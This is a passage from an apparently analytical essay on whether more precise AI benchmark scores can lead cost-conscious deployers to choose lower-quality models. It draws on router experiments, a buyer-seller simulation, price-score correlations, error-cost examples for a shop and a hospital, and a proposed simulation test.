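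*RouteAlign* (2026) describes a router that estimates how well each model would handle a request and subtracts a weighted cost. Setting the cost weight to zero raised spending from $110.42 to $124.82. Average quality over all requests rose by 0.25 points, but the average over datasets, which counts small datasets as much as large ones, fell by 0.37 points. The experiment held the quality estimates fixed, so it does not test the reversal. A test would need to vary the precision of those estimates while keeping the cost weight fixed.

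*Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (Ning, 2026) varies the help a buyer gets and lets sellers respond. The buyer is a small language model that chooses one of two subscription contracts, or neither, in 48 invented scenarios. Each seller picks one of three markups and one of three ways to describe its fees. In the "calculator" version, the model writes a formula for each contract's total price, and a program calculates the totals and picks the better offer. In the "disclosure" version, the model sees the correct totals and chooses for itself.

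| | Calculator | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| How often the buyer picks a best offer | 84.00% | 68.57% |
| Buyer's surplus if all seller choices are equally likely | 31.43 | 26.47 |
| Buyer's surplus once sellers respond (worst case) | 32.92 | 53.06 |
| Sellers' profit in that case | 49.43 | 34.92 |

The calculator makes fewer mistakes, but its remaining mistakes make high prices profitable. In one comparison, cutting a seller's markup from 4 to zero lowered its profit from 28.23 to 20.40 with the calculator, but raised it from 31.87 to 34.20 with disclosure. Sellers therefore set a markup of 4 with the calculator and no markup with disclosure.

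When Ning fixed the sellers' behaviour using 32 scenarios and tested it on the other 16, disclosure led by 25.51, with a 95% interval from 10.69 to 42.08. When the sellers could respond anew to each resampled set of scenarios, the lead ranged from −13.32 to 33.77, so the ranking is uncertain. The result supports the concern that a better chooser can get a lower payoff once sellers react. However, Ning compares two ways of choosing rather than two levels of precision, and the calculator's buyers lose mainly through higher prices, so the result is not a quality reversal.

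### A rough estimate from prices and scores

The normal model, combined with the correlation of 0.69 between price and score in Giordano and Razniewski's data, gives a rough idea of when extra precision would do harm. The calculation treats their scores as if they measured quality on a deployer's task. Price then explains about 48% of the variance in quality, and the residual variance is about 1.1 times as large as the explained part. For the most exposed deployer, which has λ = 3β/4, extra precision lowers quality only while

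k < 1/(8 × 1.1) ≈ 0.11.

The limit is lower for other deployers. Price explains less than half of the variance, so every deployer gets better expected quality with a perfect score than with no score.

A k of 0.11 is very low. In the model, k is the square of the correlation between residual quality and the part of the score that cost doesn't predict, so the limit corresponds to a correlation of about 0.34. Suppose residual quality has a standard deviation of 3 points and accuracy is near 80%, as in the retailer's example. If the benchmark matched the task perfectly, k would fall below the limit only with about 23 questions or fewer. With 500 questions there is little sampling error, so k would fall below the limit only if the mismatch between benchmark and task had a standard deviation of more than 8 points.

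The table applies these figures to a choice among ten models by a deployer with λ = 3β/4. The badly fitting benchmark's mismatch has a standard deviation of 9 points. The other two are the retailer's general benchmark and its closer test.

| Score available | k | Quality above average (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.4 |
| Badly fitting benchmark, 100 questions | 0.08 | 3.8 |
| Badly fitting benchmark, unlimited questions | 0.10 | 3.8 |
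| General benchmark, 100 questions | 0.26 | 4.0 |
| General benchmark, 500 questions | 0.42 | 4.3 |
| Closer test, 500 questions | 0.68 | 4.9 |
| Perfect score | 1 | 5.5 |

Adding questions to the general benchmark raises the quality of the chosen model, while going from 100 questions to an unlimited number on the badly fitting benchmark lowers it, because more questions cannot improve that benchmark's fit. The drop is only about a hundredth of a point.

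As in the retailer's example, the larger losses occur when a deployer that had relied on price alone starts using a benchmark, but few deployers rely on price alone. The first 100 questions of the general benchmark reduce quality for this deployer by 0.4 points. A deployer with λ = 0.9β would lose 1.3 points and would regain its original quality only when k reached 0.73.

### How badly can a benchmark fit?

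Epoch AI, a research group, publishes an index of benchmark results and tests models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes these tests, which include designing a graphic and planning a research project. A model's score is the share of requirements its work meets, and the requirements are the same as for a human employee. In October 2026, the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%.

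A model could rank high on the index and still be unable to do the work unaided. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met Epoch's employee standard in a later round, including the two at the top of the index. But a shortfall that all the models share doesn't affect which one a deployer should choose, so only mismatch that differs between models lowers k.

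Breaking scores down by type of work can reveal this kind of mismatch. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares the two leading models from October. Astra scored 166 on the overall index to Fable 5.1's 164, but 164 on software engineering to Fable 5.1's 167. A software company that looked only at the overall index would have ranked the two models in the wrong order for its purposes.

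One pair of models can't establish k, which also depends on how much quality varies among models at the same price. The same two models tied on Epoch's own tasks, so the near-tie on the overall index was a fair guide there. But those marks come from a small set of tasks at one organisation. A model marked at 65% may also have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones, so it didn't necessarily finish 65% of the work. An organisation that needed finished work would have had to correct everything. Epoch had also dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably, so the average leaves out some work that models already do well.

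### How far to trust the estimate

With only 20 models, the correlation of 0.69 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.36 to 0.87. Price could therefore explain between 13% and 75% of the variance in scores, which would put the limit on k between 0.02 and 0.38. At the upper end, lengthening a short general benchmark could lower the quality of the models deployers choose, and even perfect scores could leave some deployers with worse models than no scores would.

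Errors in the quality measure have a smaller effect. Giordano and Razniewski used a language model to check facts, and it agreed with human checkers about 80% of the time on a sample of 200. If a fifth of the variance in their scores were error unrelated to price, price would explain about 60% of the variance in true quality instead of 48%, and the limit on k would rise to 0.18. Errors in the cost measure could lower the limit, because on long coding problems quality was less closely related to actual cost than to listed price.

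Other data make a reversal look less likely. The sample of 152 models in which scores explained 10% of the variance in prices would put the limit at about 0.01. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) combines results from security benchmarks for 71 models and finds a rank correlation of only 0.04 between price and accuracy among those that developers sell online. If price doesn't predict accuracy, a deployer without scores buys the cheapest model, and scores can only lead it to spend more. However, the benchmarks mostly tested different models, so some models may have higher averages because their tests were easier.

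The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that quality rises in a straight line with cost. If quality instead rises with the logarithm of cost, as b log c, a deployer with no score prefers a model that costs b/λ, and a score can move it up or down in price. Suppose a deployer can choose from many models with prices spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, and its estimates of residual quality follow a Gumbel distribution, which economists often use in models of choice. The chance that it picks a given model is then proportional to

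exp[(b log c − λc)/s],

where s measures how widely the estimates vary and grows as scores become more precise. If the price range is wide enough, the prices it pays follow a gamma distribution with a mean of b/λ, whatever the value of s. Average spending stays the same, so better scores raise quality by the full gain in payoff. For a reversal, the deployer's preferred price would have to be near or above that of the most expensive model, so that evidence could move it only downwards.

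Results for individual shortlists can differ from these averages. Suppose a deployer chose among GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 by price alone, taking a high price as a sign of quality. It would pick Haiku, which scored lowest of the four in Giordano and Razniewski's data. On this shortlist, seeing the scores would both lower the deployer's spending and raise quality.

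### What a mistake costs

Whether a deployer is exposed to a reversal also depends on its cost weight. Zellinger and Thomson show how to estimate this from the price of error, using medical diagnosis as an example. They take an average malpractice payout of $500,000 and assume that a lawsuit follows one diagnosis in 100,000, that two thirds of lawsuits involve a real mistake, and that one diagnosis in 100 is wrong. The chance that a mistake leads to a lawsuit is then

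(2/3 × 1/100,000) / (1/100) = 1/1,500,

so the average mistake costs about $333. In a simpler job, where a mistake means that someone must spend five minutes redoing the work at $24 an hour, the price of error is $2.

As before, λ is 1 divided by the price of error in dollars. Suppose an online shop and a hospital are each choosing between Claude Fable 5.2 and a cheaper model. Fable costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so a request with 2,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens costs 5.6 cents. The same request costs 0.6 cents with the cheaper model. Based on the prices, both deployers expect Fable to be right 8 percentage points more often, but the true gap has a standard deviation of 6 points around that estimate. They then see a benchmark with k = 0.5.

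The prices of error in the table are Zellinger and Thomson's rough figures for a shop's search engine and for medical note-taking. Apart from these and Fable's prices, the inputs are assumptions. The changes are relative to having no benchmark, averaged over all the results the benchmark might show.

| | Online shop | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a mistake | $1 | $100 |
| Cost weight (λ) | 1 | 0.01 |
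| Accuracy gain needed to justify Fable | 5 points | 0.05 points |
| Chance of switching to the cheaper model | 24% | 3% |
| Change in mistakes per 1,000 requests | +6.0 | −0.5 |
| Change in running cost per 1,000 requests | −$12.00 | −$1.50 |
| Deployer's gain per 1,000 requests | $6 | $50 |

The shop has a quality reversal, but the hospital does not. The hospital switches to the cheaper model only when it looks about as accurate as Fable or better, so the benchmark helps the hospital avoid mistakes. The shop also switches when Fable looks up to 5 points better. With perfect scores, the shop would still make 3.6 more mistakes per 1,000 requests than with no scores.

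The result for the shop depends on the assumed gap of 8 points. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that for most purposes Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better than the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5. If the shop thought the same of the two models on its shortlist, it would start with the cheaper one, and a benchmark could only lead it to a better model.

The same uncertainty affects published thresholds. Zellinger and Thomson report in their abstract that reasoning models became worth their extra cost once an error cost one cent, but their detailed results put the threshold at 20 cents. Using the 20-cent figure would move the range in which precision can lower quality to between 20 and 40 cents per error, still far below the cost of most professional mistakes.

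Expensive models can be poor value when a deployer can average many answers, because averaging partly cancels random errors. *When is a better LLM worth paying for?* (2026) works through one such task. Close to the solution, Sonnet 5's price would have to fall from $3.16 to about $0.82 to compete with the best cheaper option.

### Who bears the extra mistakes?

A deployer that chooses a worse model to save money may not bear all the harm from the extra mistakes. In the earlier example with posted prices, the retailer started with no scores and then saw scores from a general benchmark of 500 questions. Per 1,000 conversations, this saved it about $16.80 in running costs but left about 15 more questions unresolved. Those questions cost the retailer $7.60 at 50 cents each, so it gained $9.20 overall.

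The customers with those 15 questions lost time, and perhaps money. If the average loss was more than about 61 cents, the customers lost more than the retailer gained. Competition might force the retailer to pass on some of its savings through lower prices, but the customers who benefited might not be the ones with unresolved questions.

Part of the retailer's saving may also be profit that the model's developer would have made on the more expensive model. Ning's results show why it matters to count both sides. Buyers were 20.14 units better off with disclosure than with the calculator, but sellers' profits were 14.51 units lower, so the total gain was only 5.64 units (figures are rounded).

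Making the retailer pay for the harm could prevent the reversal. In the normal model, more precision can lower quality only if a mistake costs the retailer between 40 and 80 cents. If the retailer had to pay customers at least 30 cents for each unresolved question, each mistake would cost it at least 80 cents, and it would use more precise scores to choose better models.

Zellinger and Thomson's figure for diagnosis also leaves out most of the harm to patients, because it counts only malpractice payouts, and by their own numbers 1,499 in 1,500 mistakes lead to no lawsuit. But even $333 is high enough that the hospital would usually want the most accurate model, so the omission might not change its choice. A reversal is more likely to hurt people when mistakes cost the deployer little money but do serious harm to someone else. For instance, a landlord who uses AI to screen tenants may lose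 little money by rejecting a good applicant, while the applicant loses a home.

Outsiders can judge such a choice more easily if the deployer records how it weighed quality against cost. In *MERCI Cards* (2026), a framework for choosing models in high-stakes fields, deployers state how much weight they give to each kind of quality, to cost and to delay. They can also set fixed limits on cost and delay, and the cost limit would protect against a reversal caused by savings.

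### How to test for a reversal directly

Researchers could run a first test with public data. The collections that Durmazkeser and colleagues used, including HELM and the Open LLM Leaderboard, store models' answers to individual questions, so researchers can simulate a benchmark of 25, 100 or 1,000 questions by drawing that many at random. They would need to add newer models, each model's actual cost per task, and any waiting lists, usage limits or outages customers would face.

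They would also need a separate measure of quality. If the same questions provided both the score and the measure of quality, the test would leave out mismatch. They could use hand-graded work like Epoch's, or assign models to people at random. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, used random assignment in a pilot described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, with either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight. This method measures what a model adds to real work, but using it on dozens of models would be expensive.

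Simulated deployers would then choose from shortlists of about ten models, first without scores and then with scores from increasingly long benchmarks. Each deployer would keep the same λ throughout and estimate quality from price and score, using a relation fitted to models outside its shortlist. Researchers would repeat this for a range of λ values and record the average quality, cost and payoff of the chosen models at each benchmark length. A second set of deployers would discount quality for poor availability instead of subtracting cost.

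Other simulated deployers could follow rules that organisations use. One might always choose the model with the top score, and another might have a fixed budget. A third could use the formula in *MERCI Cards*, which rescales quality and cost so that the lowest value on the shortlist becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Random error usually widens the range of scores, so removing it makes each real point of quality count for more relative to cost. For this deployer, extra precision acts partly like a lower λ, which should make a reversal less likely.

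A test of the reversal should calculate uncertainty by resampling whole models and tasks, because millions of simulated choices would not make up for a small number of models or tasks. Ning faced the same problem, with more than 30,000 decisions but only 48 scenarios, and resampled whole scenarios.

The test would confirm a reversal if, for some deployers with a fixed λ, a longer benchmark lowered both the average quality and the average cost of the chosen models without lowering the average payoff. The drop in quality should disappear when researchers give every model the same price or set λ to zero. If it remained, or if the payoff also fell, the explanation would be that deployers were misreading the scores, not cost. In the version with access limits, the drop should disappear when every model is equally available.

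The test would be evidence against a reversal if quality stayed level or rose at every benchmark length, including for deployers with λ between β/2 and β, and if the results were precise enough to rule out a drop of, say, half a point. If quality dropped only between having no scores and having scores from the first few dozen questions, that would support the rough estimate above. A drop between 500 and 2,000 questions would contradict the estimate and give benchmark builders more reason to worry.

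Simulations cannot show whether real organisations would act on the scores. To find out, researchers could randomly give some companies benchmark results from 50 questions and others results from 500, record which models they bought, and have independent graders mark the models' work.
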